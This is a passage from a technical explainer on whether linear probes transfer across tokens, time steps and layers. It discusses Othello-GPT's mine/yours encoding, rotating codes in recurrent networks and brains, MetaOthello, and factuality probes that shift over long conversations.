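to the activation. Over a whole game, a black disc contributes $+u$ about half the time and $-u$ the other half, and so does a white disc. The two averages coincide, so a linear probe that trains on all the moves together has almost nothing to separate along $u$. A probe with a hidden layer can do better by combining two facts, whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player. Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probes had learned to do this.

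### Why the error was 20% and not chance

The flip hides only a square's colour from a probe trained on all the moves. The probe can still read whether the square is empty, because that doesn't depend on whose turn it is. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced how the network gets this information. Each token names the square just filled, and a filled square never becomes empty again, so the network only has to collect the squares named so far. Attention heads in the first layer do this. A linear probe told empty squares from filled ones with 76.8% accuracy before those heads and 98.9% right after them.

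The expected error is then close to the one that Li and colleagues reported. Always answering "empty" gives an error of 47%, so about 47% of squares hold a disc. A probe that recognizes every empty square but guesses the colour of each disc at random would be wrong on about 23.5% of squares. The linear probes on the trained network had errors between 20.4% and 23.1%, depending on the layer.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) suggests why linear probes for absolute colour did slightly better than chance. It compares probes that read the network's activations with probes that read only a list of who placed a disc where, ignoring later flips. Adding the activations to this list changed the accuracy for black, white and empty by −0.001, so the linear probes got nothing from the network beyond the original placements. Those placements are a fair guide to colour because some discs never flip, or flip back.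 When the labels were relative to the player about to move, adding the activations raised accuracy by 0.180.

### Mine and yours

Nanda and colleagues adopted this relative labelling. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, which is equivalent to using the product $p_t c$ as the label. They could then train a single linear probe on all the moves of the game. The table compares accuracies (in percent) at three depths of the network.

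| Probe and labels | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| With a hidden layer, black/white/empty | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

The simpler probe with the new labels beats the more complex one with the old labels at each of these layers. (Nanda and colleagues' accuracy of 75% for the linear black/white/empty probe is lower than the 79.6% that corresponds to Li and colleagues' best error rate, but both are near the coin-toss figure.)

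Whether Othello-GPT has a stable format from move to move therefore depends on the labels. With black and white as labels, the transfer matrix between moves would look like a checkerboard, with scores near 1 for pairs of positions with the same player to move and near 0 for the others. With mine and yours as labels, the same activations would give high scores for every pair.

The relabelling here depends only on whose turn it is and follows the same rule at every move. That makes it less arbitrary than choosing new labels freely at each position, which would let an experimenter make any flip disappear. It also fits the task, because the legal moves for black become the legal moves for white if every disc changes colour, so a network that records ownership needs only one procedure for both players. Nanda and colleagues found separate evidence that the network distinguishes the player about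 to move from the opponent. Some of its attention heads attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's moves, so each head switches between odd and even positions from one move to the next.

Editing the activations gives stronger evidence. Nanda took the residual stream after layer 4 and reversed its component along the mine/yours direction for one square. The network then gave much more probability to moves that were legal only on the edited board. These were case studies, and some needed a larger edit or a different layer. In a systematic test, Nanda and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' editing test on 1,000 positions, but added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the stream at every layer. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors per position, about as few as Li and colleagues' edits, which used a nonlinear probe.

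Nanda's edits also tested transfer, because the directions came from a probe trained at layer 6 on positions with black to play. That probe read the board well at layer 4, and less well at layers 3 and 7. The evidence covers the middle of the game best. Nanda excluded the first and last five moves when training and scoring the probes, partly because the activation at the first move is about 20 times longer than at any other. Nanda and colleagues trained on whole games and found that accuracy falls towards the end. From about move 30, the network also sometimes computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes can read the full board. The same edits still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors against 1.988 without them.

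Later work has mostly confirmed this account and examined what else the code contains. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the network keeps a second copy of the board, as the networks in Jiang's tracking tasks did. After layer 5, a linear probe for each square was 99.4% accurate. When the experimenters deleted the two directions that the probe used and trained a new probe on what was left, it scored 33%. The paper treats this as chance and concludes that the representation is unique. But always answering "empty" should be right about half the time, so 33% is chance only if the scoring gives the three answers equal weight. If it does, Othello-GPT has one linear code for each square at that layer, and a failed transfer there would not be a reason to look for a second one. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*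 (2026) keeps the relative labels and looks for the structure that 64 separate probes ignore, since the square and the owner of its disc are distinct concepts.

### Rotating memories in recurrent networks

A sign flip is a special case because it keeps the code on one line. More generally, a code can rotate into directions it didn't use before. Recurrent networks are a clear example. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time, updating a single vector, the hidden state, that holds everything it remembers. Here the sites are time steps.

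In *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024) trained recurrent neural networks on N-back tasks, a standard test of working memory. The network sees six pictures of objects in sequence and decides whether each object matches the one shown one, two or three pictures earlier. Depending on the task, the objects must match in location, category or identity. The network therefore has to remember earlier objects while new ones arrive.

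Lei and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read properties such as an object's location from the hidden state when the object appeared, but these classifiers did not generalize well to later steps. They did better at the steps where the network had to compare the old object with the new one, so the code seems to turn partway back towards its original form at recall. By contrast, a classifier for the object on screen at one step worked almost equally well for the object on screen at any other step. The network therefore stores each new object in the same format at first and changes that format over later steps.

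To find out whether the change was a rotation, they used orthogonal Procrustes analysis. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be a set of vectors at one site, and the rows of $Y$ the corresponding vectors at another. The analysis looks for the matrix $Q$ that brings the first set as close as possible to the second:

$$\min_Q \; \lVert Y - XQ \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } Q^{\mathsf T} Q = I.$$

The condition $Q^{\mathsf T} Q = I$ allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) gives an exact solution for the $Q$ that minimizes the distance between $XQ$ and $Y$. Because $Q$ can't change the lengths in $X$, minimizing this distance is the same as maximizing the overlap between $XQ$ and $Y$. The singular value decomposition $X^{\mathsf T}Y = U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$ factors $X^{\mathsf T}Y$ into two rotations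 and a set of stretches, and dropping the stretches gives $Q = UV^{\mathsf T}$.

Lei and colleagues trained four classifiers at each time step, each separating one of four possible locations from the other three. The classifiers' directions form a shape with four corners. The researchers rotated the shape from one time step to fit the shape from another, with one overall scaling factor. The rotated directions classified locations at the new step nearly as accurately as classifiers trained there.

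That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two four-cornered shapes with the same lengths and angles can be rotated onto each other exactly in the hidden state's 256 or 512 dimensions (the number depends on the type of network). Four classifiers that each pick out one location from the rest are likely to form much the same shape wherever they are. A good fit therefore mainly shows that the four locations remain about equally distinct.

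When Lei and colleagues applied the rotation fitted for one object to another object of the same age, the reconstructed classifiers still worked. The network thus applies a common transformation to the objects in its memory, whatever they are and whenever they appeared. Accuracy dropped when they used the rotation from the next time step for the same object, and they concluded that the transformation is not stable over time.

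The drop shows that no single fitted rotation works for every step, but the network could still be rotating its whole hidden state in the same way at each step. The code would then occupy different directions at ages one and two. Each fit uses only four vectors, so it determines how $Q$ acts on a small part of the space and is unreliable elsewhere. A rotation fitted at one age could therefore fail at another even if a single rotation described both. Fitting one rotation to several successive steps at once, then applying it to steps left out of the fit, would test this.

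### Moving codes for speech

The brain appears to do something similar with speech sounds. Gwilliams, King and colleagues (2022), in *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*, recorded the magnetic fields around the heads of 21 people for two hours each as they listened to short stories. They found that the brain holds the three most recent speech sounds at once and keeps information about each one long after it ends. The pattern of activity for each sound changes meanwhile, so a classifier trained on one moment after the sound begins soon fails on later moments.

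*A predictive learning model can simulate temporal dynamics and context effects* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in an artificial recurrent network that had no knowledge of language. The network was trained on 6,000 hours of audiobooks to predict the next 120 milliseconds of sound. Speech sounds in the test recordings lasted about 84 milliseconds on average, but linear classifiers could identify a sound from the network's activations over a window of 540 milliseconds, starting 180 milliseconds before the sound began. The activations therefore carry information about several sounds at once.

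Liu and colleagues then ran the transfer test between time steps. Counting only accuracies above 0.4 (the baseline was 0.11), a sound was readable for more than 200 milliseconds, but each classifier worked for at most 100 milliseconds. The transfer matrix had the long, narrow diagonal band of a moving code, much like the one from the brain recordings. A matrix computed from the sound's frequency content alone lacked this band, so the network must have acquired the moving code in training. The network also encodes sounds that haven't started yet, which recordings of people listening to continuous speech mostly don't show.

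The proposed purpose of a moving code is to keep successive items apart. The words "cat" and "tack" contain the same three sounds in opposite orders. If a listener's memory kept only the sum of a fixed vector for each sound, both words would produce the same sum, and the memory would lose the order. If each vector instead rotates as its sound ages, the "k" that opens "cat" and the "k" that closes "tack" point in different directions at the end of the word, so the sums differ. The same cells can then hold several sounds at once, but reading them requires a different readout for each age.

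This argument applies to any system that keeps its memory in one vector. A transformer has less need for a moving code, because it has a separate vector for each token position and can attend back to earlier ones. The flip in Othello-GPT comes instead from the players alternating turns. Codes in recurrent networks and brains rotate as memories age, but that alone is not a reason to expect the same in a transformer.

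Codes for successive items can also partly overlap. *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words* reports recordings from a region that prepares speech, made in the 0.7 seconds before the signal to speak. Decoders trained on the third sound of the planned word distinguished sounds in second position with an AUC of 0.73, and the reverse transfer gave 0.75. Both would be 0.5 if the codes were perpendicular. The codes could still be mostly separate. If a decoder trained and tested on the same position had an AUC of, say, 0.95, a transfer score of 0.73 would put the two directions nearly 70 degrees apart.

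Liu and colleagues also give a reason for caution about the claim in Gwilliams and colleagues' title that the code is invariant to position. The evidence for that claim is that classifiers trained on the first sound of a word transfer partly to later sounds. Classifiers also transferred partly in the artificial network, but the amount of transfer between positions correlated at 0.97 with the amount found using the raw acoustics alone. Partial transfer could therefore mean only that a vowel sounds similar wherever it occurs in a word.

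### One network, two vocabularies

Renaming a game's tokens leaves its underlying states unchanged, so a renamed game is a good place to test for a rotation. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers the same size as Othello-GPT on pairs of games that share a board. One variant, Iago, is ordinary Othello with a scrambled vocabulary, so the token for one square in Othello stands for a different square in Iago. Other variants change the rules. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line, and in DelFlank, the trapped discs are removed.

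Chawla and colleagues trained mine/yours/empty probes for each game in a network that had learned both. They measured the cosine between corresponding directions, before and after the rotation that best aligned the two sets.

| Pair of games | Cosine before rotation | Cosine after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip | about 0.95 | up to 0.05 higher |
| Ordinary Othello and DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
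| Ordinary Othello and Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random probes | 0.03 | 0.68 |

Before rotation, the probes for ordinary Othello and Iago are as unrelated as random ones, and after it they nearly coincide. However, a rotation also brings random probes to an average cosine of 0.68 (last row), because it is fitted to and scored on the same 192 directions (three for each of 64 squares). A rotation of a 512-dimensional space has $512 \times 511 / 2 = 130{,}816$ free parameters, more than the $192 \times 512 = 98{,}304$ numbers in the directions it has to match. Against that baseline, the 0.98 for Iago is impressive, and the result for DelFlank is less so.

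Chawla and colleagues then ran a test without this weakness. They pooled activations from matching games of ordinary Othello and Iago over all layers and positions, and fitted one rotation on a training set. On test games, they gave the network an ordinary game, rotated its activations at one layer, let it finish, and compared its predictions with the legal moves in Iago. Their score is 1 for the best possible predictions and 0 for uniform guessing. Without the rotation it was −2.9, because the network gave high probability to moves in the wrong vocabulary. With the rotation it was close to 1 at every layer but the last. One rotation therefore works on new games and at different layers, and the network's later layers can use the rotated activations.

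They also edited boards in one game with the probes of another, and the edits worked nearly as well as those made with the game's own probes. This held even for DelFlank, where the cosine of 0.67 corresponds to an angle of about 48 degrees. An edit at that angle still pushes the activation two thirds as far in the right direction as an aligned edit of the same size would. Edits can therefore succeed, and transfer scores can be high, despite a good deal of rotation.

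### Telling a rotation from a loss

A similar procedure can show whether a state that a frozen probe fails to read at a new token position has turned or disappeared. The experimenter runs the network on many texts in which the state is the same at both positions and subtracts the average vector at each. Then the experimenter fits $Q$ on one group of texts, with the vectors from the new position as $X$ and those from the old position as $Y$. On the remaining texts, the frozen probe reads the rotated vectors,

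$$s = (x_{\text{new}}\,Q)\cdot w + b,$$

with $b$ adjusted for the subtracted average. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) follows the same routine between layers. It fits a rotation from each layer to a target layer on a calibration sample and applies it to validation data, so that whatever change remains can count as a step of reasoning and not as a change of coordinates.

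| Frozen probe | Frozen probe after rotation | Local probe | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Same or similar direction |
| Far below chance | High | High | Reversed direction |
| Near chance | High | High | Rotated code |
| Near chance | Near chance | High | State present, but not as a rotated copy |
| Near chance | Near chance | Near chance | No linear readout found |

The texts left out of the fit should include states that were absent from the fitted texts. Suppose the key in the earlier story can be in four places, and that at "shelf" the network represents them as compass points, with the drawer at north, the shelf at east, the table at south and the bag at west. At "plant" everything has turned by 90 degrees. A rotation fitted to the drawer and shelf stories correctly predicts the positions for the table and bag stories. If the network had instead swapped the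 table and the bag at "plant", a rotation would fit the first two places just as well but give wrong predictions for the other two. Two places are enough for this test because all four lie in one plane. If each had its own dimension, the drawer and shelf stories would give no information about the table, and the experimenter would need to fit examples covering all the directions in use and hold back new combinations of states for the test.

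One objection is that a map with enough freedom can align anything with anything. This is true for a single two-valued state, because any direction can be rotated onto any other. Since $(xQ)\cdot w = x\cdot(Qw)$, applying a frozen probe after a rotation is the same as applying a probe with a new direction. If the experimenter chose $Q$ to suit that one state, the result would amount to retraining the probe, and "the code has rotated" would mean only that the code has a different direction.

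The claim that codes rotate between positions is meaningful when one rotation has to fit many states at once. A rotation can't separate overlapping clusters or change the angles between the codes for different squares or places, so it succeeds only if the whole arrangement is preserved. A general linear map has no such limit, but the extra freedom doesn't always help. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) mapped activations between language models that had each learned a different language, and checked whether each mapped vector landed nearest to its counterpart. This happened 0.2% of the time without any map and 88.7% of the time with one rotation. A general linear map and a small neural network reduced the average squared error further, from 0.689 to 0.439 and 0.456 respectively, but they found the right counterpart less often than the rotation did.

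A control with shuffled pairs shows how much agreement the fitting itself creates. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which compares independently trained models, reports a similarity of 0.77 in late layers after rotation, compared with 0.40 for shuffled data. Without the shuffled control, a reader might attribute all of the 0.77 to shared structure.

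## Codes that belong to one kind of token, or change as the context grows

Many failures of frozen probes follow no simple rule such as a flip or a rotation. The network may use the token where the probe was trained differently from the token where it was tested, or the text between them may have changed what the network represents.

If a probe for "the key is on the shelf", trained at the word "shelf", fails a few sentences later, the state may be missing there, as the contents of most boxes seemed to be at CodeLlama's last token. In that case, a probe trained at the later token fails too.

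Alternatively, the later token may encode the key's location differently because it serves a different function. In that case, a local probe succeeds where the frozen one fails, and the network still answers questions about the key correctly.

The code may also stay the same while the value changes. Suppose the story continues "Ana moves the cup to the drawer", and the network wrongly updates the key's location as well. The frozen probe now gives "not on the shelf", which correctly describes the network's state but not the story. The network then completes "The key is in the" with "drawer".

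| At the later token | Local probe | Frozen probe | The network's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State missing | Fails | Fails | May be right, by attending back |
| Different code | Succeeds | Fails | Right |
| Same code, changed value | Fails or finds a reversed direction | Disagrees with the true label | Agree with the frozen probe |

It is hard to tell whether a network has changed the value it stores or the code it uses to store it. If the network reverses the key's place in every story, a local probe trained on the true labels will learn the reversed direction and score perfectly. The same thing happens if the network stores the correct place but flips the sign of the code. The activations are the same in both cases, so no probe for that one state can separate them. Distinguishing them requires evidence from the network's answers, or from other facts that the same probe can read at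 the same token.

### Variables that a transformer keeps and drops

*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) maps which positions hold which variables in a five-layer transformer. The network was trained on artificial 32-token sentences, each grown from a single root symbol by fixed rules that repeatedly replace every symbol with a pair of symbols. Each pair of tokens has a parent symbol, each group of four has a grandparent, and so on up to the root. No two symbols can produce the same pair, so the tokens determine all 31 hidden symbols. The trained network's predictions were close to the theoretical optimum at every position.

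Instead of predicting variables from activations, Cagnetta and Acevedo fitted each activation as a sum of contributions from all 63 variables at once, 32 tokens and 31 hidden symbols:

$$x_l(t) = \mu + \sum_Z a_Z(z) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, $a_Z(z)$ is the vector that variable $Z$ contributes when its value is $z$, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the activation that no such sum can fit. The strength of a variable's code is the share of the activation's variance that its contribution explains.

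A parent symbol is correlated with the tokens below it, so a linear probe recovers 11% to 23% of the parent's variance even where the network encodes only those tokens. The joint fit gives the parent no strength there. Probes can also mislead on short prefixes. Only 256 prefixes are possible at position 2, fewer than the 768 numbers in the activation, so a linear probe can read any fact about them even from a random layer.

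In the first layer, odd positions mostly hold the current token, and even positions mostly hold the parent of the pair that has just ended. In the third layer, the symbol for the first four tokens accounts for 99% of the variance at position 4 and 70%, 36% and 16% at the next three positions. The network drops it at position 8, where the symbol for the first eight tokens accounts for 83%. That symbol fades too and is gone by position 16. This makes sense for a network that predicts the next token, because a group's symbol contains everything about the group that is relevant to later tokens, so the symbols beneath it become redundant.

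The table shows the strength, in percent, of the symbol for tokens 17 to 24 at the end of that group, one position later and seven positions later.

| Layer | Position 24 | Position 25 | Position 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 79 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 52 | 20 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The last layer mostly prepares the output. At position 30, the pair that has just ended accounts for 8% of the variance, and the upcoming pair accounts for 51%. The symbol for the first 16 tokens accounts for 31.5% at position 20, 0.1% at position 21 and 13% at position 24. Positions 20 and 24 both end a group of four, so this code belongs to a particular kind of token. An experimenter who probed only position 21 might conclude that the network had forgotten the symbol.

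However, a weak code can still be readable. In layer 3, a linear readout recovers the symbol for the first eight tokens almost perfectly at positions where the symbol's code explains less than about 10% of the variance, because that code has its own directions. The map shows where a variable dominates the activation, but finding where it is readable requires a local probe. The fit also covers only sums of single-variable codes. In layer 4 it leaves 30% to 50% of the variance unexplained at most positions, and a variable with no strength of its own could still contribute to that remainder in combination with others. The results come from one grammar and one training run.

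### Whether the fading code keeps its direction

A code's strength doesn't show whether a frozen probe would transfer from position 24 to position 31, because the code's direction could stay fixed or change as the code fades. Cagnetta and Acevedo provide partial evidence from the layer's autocorrelation, which is the average dot product between the activations at two positions after centring and rescaling. A variable contributes to the autocorrelation by itself only if its directions at the two positions are at least partly aligned. In layers 3 and 4, they compared position 31 with the positions four to seven tokens earlier. The code for tokens 17 to 24 accounted for 74% to 83% of the autocorrelation, so this code keeps at least part of its direction.

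The same quantities would give the angle, though the paper doesn't report it. If $C$ is the variable's contribution to the autocorrelation between positions $s$ and $t$, and $S_s$ and $S_t$ are its strengths there, then

$$\cos\theta = \frac{C}{\sqrt{S_s\,S_t}}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two codes. With layer 3's strengths of 0.90 at position 24 and 0.026 at position 31, a contribution of 0.15 would mean that the direction hadn't changed at all, and 0.075 would mean that it had turned by about 60 degrees. Cagnetta and Acevedo leave open how much of a layer's memory lies along fixed directions and how much in codes that turn, and propose comparing the autocorrelation with a fuller matrix of correlations that also registers turned codes.

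They also studied ordinary language models, where nobody knows the true variables, so they used features from sparse autoencoders instead. These autoencoders learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of them. In Gemma 2 2B, the 1,000 most active features of each layer stayed on for an average of 1.1 consecutive tokens at the bottom of the network and up to 1.8 in higher layers. When they shuffled the tokens within each text, the average stayed between 1.1 and 1.3, so the longer runs depend on token order.

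These runs are short, but the network may keep the content for longer than a run lasts. Each feature corresponds to a fixed direction, so it switches off when the content is gone and also when the network starts encoding the same content in another direction. Some gaps may be noise in the readout. For a typical feature, 5% to 11% of runs are followed by exactly one inactive token before the feature switches back on.

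### When a local probe misses a code that is there

A local linear probe can also fail because the code isn't linear. Csordás, Manning and colleagues found such a code in gated recurrent networks (GRUs), which use learned gates to control how much of each new input enters the hidden state (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). The networks read up to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30, then had to repeat them in order, so the hidden state at the end of the input had to contain the whole sequence.

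Large networks (512 or 1,024 hidden units) stored each item in its own subspace. The gates for different coordinates closed at different times, which froze each group of coordinates on one item. A probe for the first item would not work for the second, even though a local probe could read each one.

Networks with hidden states of 48 or 64 numbers could not give each token a separate direction at each position, because nine positions with 30 possible tokens each would need 270 distinguishable directions. Instead, the networks gave each token the same direction at every position and marked the position by size, with later items at smaller scales. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. It resembles a decimal number such as 0.527, in which the first digit is easy to get from the number's size, but the second becomes easy to get only after subtracting 0.5. Similarly, when the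 networks repeat the sequence, they output the largest item, receive it back as the next input, and subtract it from the hidden state, which leaves the next item as the largest.

To test this account, the experimenters tried to replace one item in the hidden state so that the network would repeat the altered sequence. For the 64-number network, swapping a linear subspace for each item never worked, and swapping subspaces for pairs of neighbouring items worked 1% of the time. Adding the difference between the new and old token's vectors, scaled for the position, worked 87% of the time. Removing the scale's learned dependence on position cut the success rate to 21%.

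On the same network, neither a linear probe nor one with a hidden layer could decode the sequence in a single step, but probes that removed one item at a time could. A frozen linear probe would also be misleading. The network represents a given token with the same direction whichever item it is, so a probe for "the second item is K" can have exactly the right direction and still mostly detect whether the first item is K, because the first item's vector is larger.

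In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), linear probes for each item of a sequence were nearly perfect on plain recurrent networks but less accurate at some positions in two gated designs, GRUs and LSTMs. Magnitude codes could explain the lower accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the networks use them. Csordás and colleagues think transformers might learn such codes too, but they didn't test any transformers.

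### Who did what to whom

A noun's vector mostly concerns that noun, while the vector at the full stop can summarize the sentence. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) probed both vectors for whether a particular person in the sentence is the agent (who acts) or the patient (who is acted on). Each of their 2,400 sentences paired a doctor with a nurse, a teacher with a student, or a driver with a passenger. Each person appeared in both roles and in both positions, as in "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The doctor was treated by the nurse".

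At the end of the sentence, linear probes identified the role with 0.975 to 0.989 accuracy in three language models when the same noun pair appeared in training and testing. The experimenters then trained on two noun pairs and tested on the third. The table gives the accuracies, and chance is 0.50.

| Token | Same noun pair | New noun pair |
|---|---|---|
| The noun itself | not reported | 0.594 to 0.644 |
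| End of the sentence | 0.975 to 0.989 | 0.283 |

The probes transfer a little to new nouns at the noun itself, but fall well below chance at the end of the sentence. This measures transfer between noun pairs at each token, not from one token to the other. It still suggests that the model encodes the role differently at the two tokens, since the code at the noun is partly general and the code at the end of the sentence seems specific to particular nouns.

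Accuracy at the noun is low partly because the text sometimes hasn't determined the noun's role yet, a cause the paper doesn't discuss. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The doctor was treated by the nurse" are identical up to "doctor". Later words can't affect the vector at "doctor", so any probe must give the same answer for both sentences. When the doctor comes second, the verb has already appeared and the role is available. With half the sentences at chance and half perfect, the best possible accuracy is 0.75. If the study's other sentence types have the same limit, a score of 0.644 is more than halfway from chance to that maximum. The labels should account for roles that are still undetermined at the first noun.

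Scores of 0.594 to 0.644 are still weak evidence for a general code. When the experimenters projected the vectors onto 16 random directions, the same kind of probe scored 0.575 to 0.713 on new noun pairs, about as well as with the whole vector.

Dawlah and colleagues attribute the score of 0.283 to their probing setup because every part of the activation they tested showed the same inversion. One of those parts, a small component that researchers can translate into vocabulary words, scored 0.320 in all three models. Three models are unlikely to invert to the same degree by coincidence, so the cause more likely lies in the sentences or the scoring.

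The label itself is a likely source of trouble at the end of the sentence. "The target is the agent" is clear at the noun, because the target is the current token. But nothing in a finished sentence shows which of its two nouns the experimenter chose as the target. A probe can learn from the training sentences that the doctor is the agent, but this rule doesn't help it classify a sentence about a teacher and a student.

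This explains why transfer fails but not why accuracy falls below chance. As a rough estimate, the angle formula for two clouds converts a frozen accuracy of 0.283 and a local accuracy of about 0.98 into a cosine of about −0.28, or an angle of about 106 degrees. The codes for different noun pairs would then be nearly perpendicular and only slightly reversed, whereas the reversal in Othello-GPT is exact.

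A property of the whole sentence, such as grammaticality, doesn't have this problem with labels. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes for whether a sentence is grammatical did better on the error type they were trained on than on others. This advantage averaged 14.0% at the critical word, where the error arises, and 6.6% at the end of the sentence. The code for grammaticality is therefore more general at the end, the opposite of the pattern for roles, so the best token to probe depends on the state.

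The models may also use the two tokens differently. In one of the three models, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, Dawlah and colleagues deleted ten directions from the component that translates into words. Accuracy on questions about who did what fell from 0.990 to 0.740 when they deleted the directions at the noun, but was 0.991 when they deleted them at the end of the sentence. Deleting random directions had almost no effect. In Qwen3.6-27B, the ten-direction deletions caused no specific damage at either token.

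A direct transfer test would need one label with the same meaning at both tokens, such as "the doctor is the agent". The experimenter could train a probe at "doctor" in sentences where the doctor comes second, then apply the frozen probe at the full stop.

### A factuality probe in a long conversation

So far the tokens themselves differed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, kept the token the same and changed the conversation before it. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, supplied both possible answers in turn, and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". A linear probe learned to tell factual answers from non-factual ones on generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then measured how well the probe separated the two answers:

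$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \big[\phi(q, a^+_q) - \phi(q, a^-_q)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, and $a^+_q$ and $a^-_q$ are the factual and non-factual answers to question $q$. The margin is positive when the factual answers score higher overall. A constant added to every score cancels in the subtraction, so a threshold that fails to transfer can't make the margin negative.

In the first experiment, they trained the probe with no earlier conversation, then told the model that it was opposite day and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. After the instruction and two examples, the margin on new factual questions became negative. The same happened with a probe for ethical answers, and with both probes in a second model, Qwen3 14B.

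The probe may have detected the answer the model was about to give rather than the true one. Suppose a true answer adds 1 to one coordinate of the activation and a false answer subtracts 1, while an expected answer adds 2 to another coordinate and an unexpected answer subtracts 2. Without any context, the true answer is also the expected one, so the probe's direction is proportional to (1, 2) and a true answer scores 1 + 4 = 5. On opposite day, the true answer is unexpected and scores 1 − 4 = −3. If the training data include both contexts, the second coordinate no longer predicts the truth, so the probe relies on the first.

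Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set for their main experiments. They then replayed two conversations that the model had not produced. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), became negative. Probes trained without the opposite-day prompts gave similar results in these conversations.

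The model's answers changed too. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the factual label.

| Questions about | No context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

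The labels for consciousness are open to dispute, since the researchers chose which answer to whether the model has experiences counts as "factual". The chakras conversation is useful partly because its answers are less ambiguous.

### A changed value or a changed format?

On one reading, the probe still works and the model now represents different answers as true. Its answers support this, because they moved in the same direction as the margin. If only the format had changed in Gemma, its answers about chakras should have stayed as accurate as before, just as Othello-GPT still predicts legal moves even though the sign of its code changes at every move.

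The code may represent what the current speaker believes. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker. Both speakers would agree on generic questions, so a speaker-relative code would keep the margin steady on those. A single fixed code could therefore produce all these results, much as the labels "mine" and "yours" did for Othello. The opposite-day results also fit, since a speaker told to give false answers doesn't have to believe them.

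Lampinen and colleagues interpret their results as the model playing a role, not as a change in its underlying knowledge. The weaker effect of stories fits this interpretation, since an author doesn't have to believe the story. When the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model wrote one, the margins for questions about the story's claims changed much less than in the conversations. In another test, Lampinen and colleagues added a final exchange to the chakras conversation in which the model criticized its earlier replies, and the margin moved only part of the way back towards the factual answers.

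The other reading is that the code for truth changes sign for some topics in some contexts. The generic questions rule out a general flip or rotation of the code at answer tokens, because that would have inverted the probe's readings on them too, and they show that a long context doesn't by itself break the probe. But they can't rule out a change confined to questions about chakras. The experimenters also trained the probe on generic questions, so it should be most reliable on them.

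A steering experiment gives the format reading some support. Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe at the token before the answer to predict whether the answer should be "Yes", then pushed the activation along the probe's direction. Without any context, this made the model answer "Yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it answer "No" more often, as expected if the code's sign had reversed. After the consciousness conversation, the effect was about the same as without context. So the format may have changed in one conversation and not in the other. However, this probe reads a different token from the factuality probe, and Lampinen and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the factuality direction.

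After the exchange in which the model criticized itself, the margin for generic questions fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. A drop in the margin is therefore weak evidence of a changed value unless the answers change too.

Editing the answer token might distinguish the two readings, whereas a new probe trained on the chakras questions at the end of the conversation should find a reversed direction under either one. The experimenter could push the activation at a supplied "Yes" towards the factual side of the frozen direction, let the model continue, and see whether it defends the answer or takes it back. If only the value has changed, the push should make the model defend its "Yes" more often both before and after the conversation. If the code has changed sign, the push should make the model defend its "Yes" more often before the conversation and less often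 after it. The test assumes that later layers use the direction, which the experimenter can check first on the generic questions.

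## Transfer between layers

An experimenter can also keep the token fixed and move a probe up or down the network. A frozen probe has an advantage here that it lacks between tokens, because the vector at a later layer contains the vector from the earlier one. Leaving out the token position, which stays the same, the equation for the residual stream is $x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l$. Adding up the layers from $l$ to $m$ gives

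$$x_m = x_l + \sum_{k=l}^{m-1} F_k,$$

so a probe with direction $w$ and constant $b$ from layer $l$ gives the score

$$s_m = w\cdot x_m + b = s_l + \sum_{k=l}^{m-1} w\cdot F_k.$$

The score changes only by what the layers in between write along $w$. If they write nothing there, every story keeps its score, so accuracy and AUC stay the same. Suppose layer 4 writes the key's location into the vector at "shelf". A probe trained just after layer 4 will still work just after layer 6, even if layers 5 and 6 do nothing related to keys.

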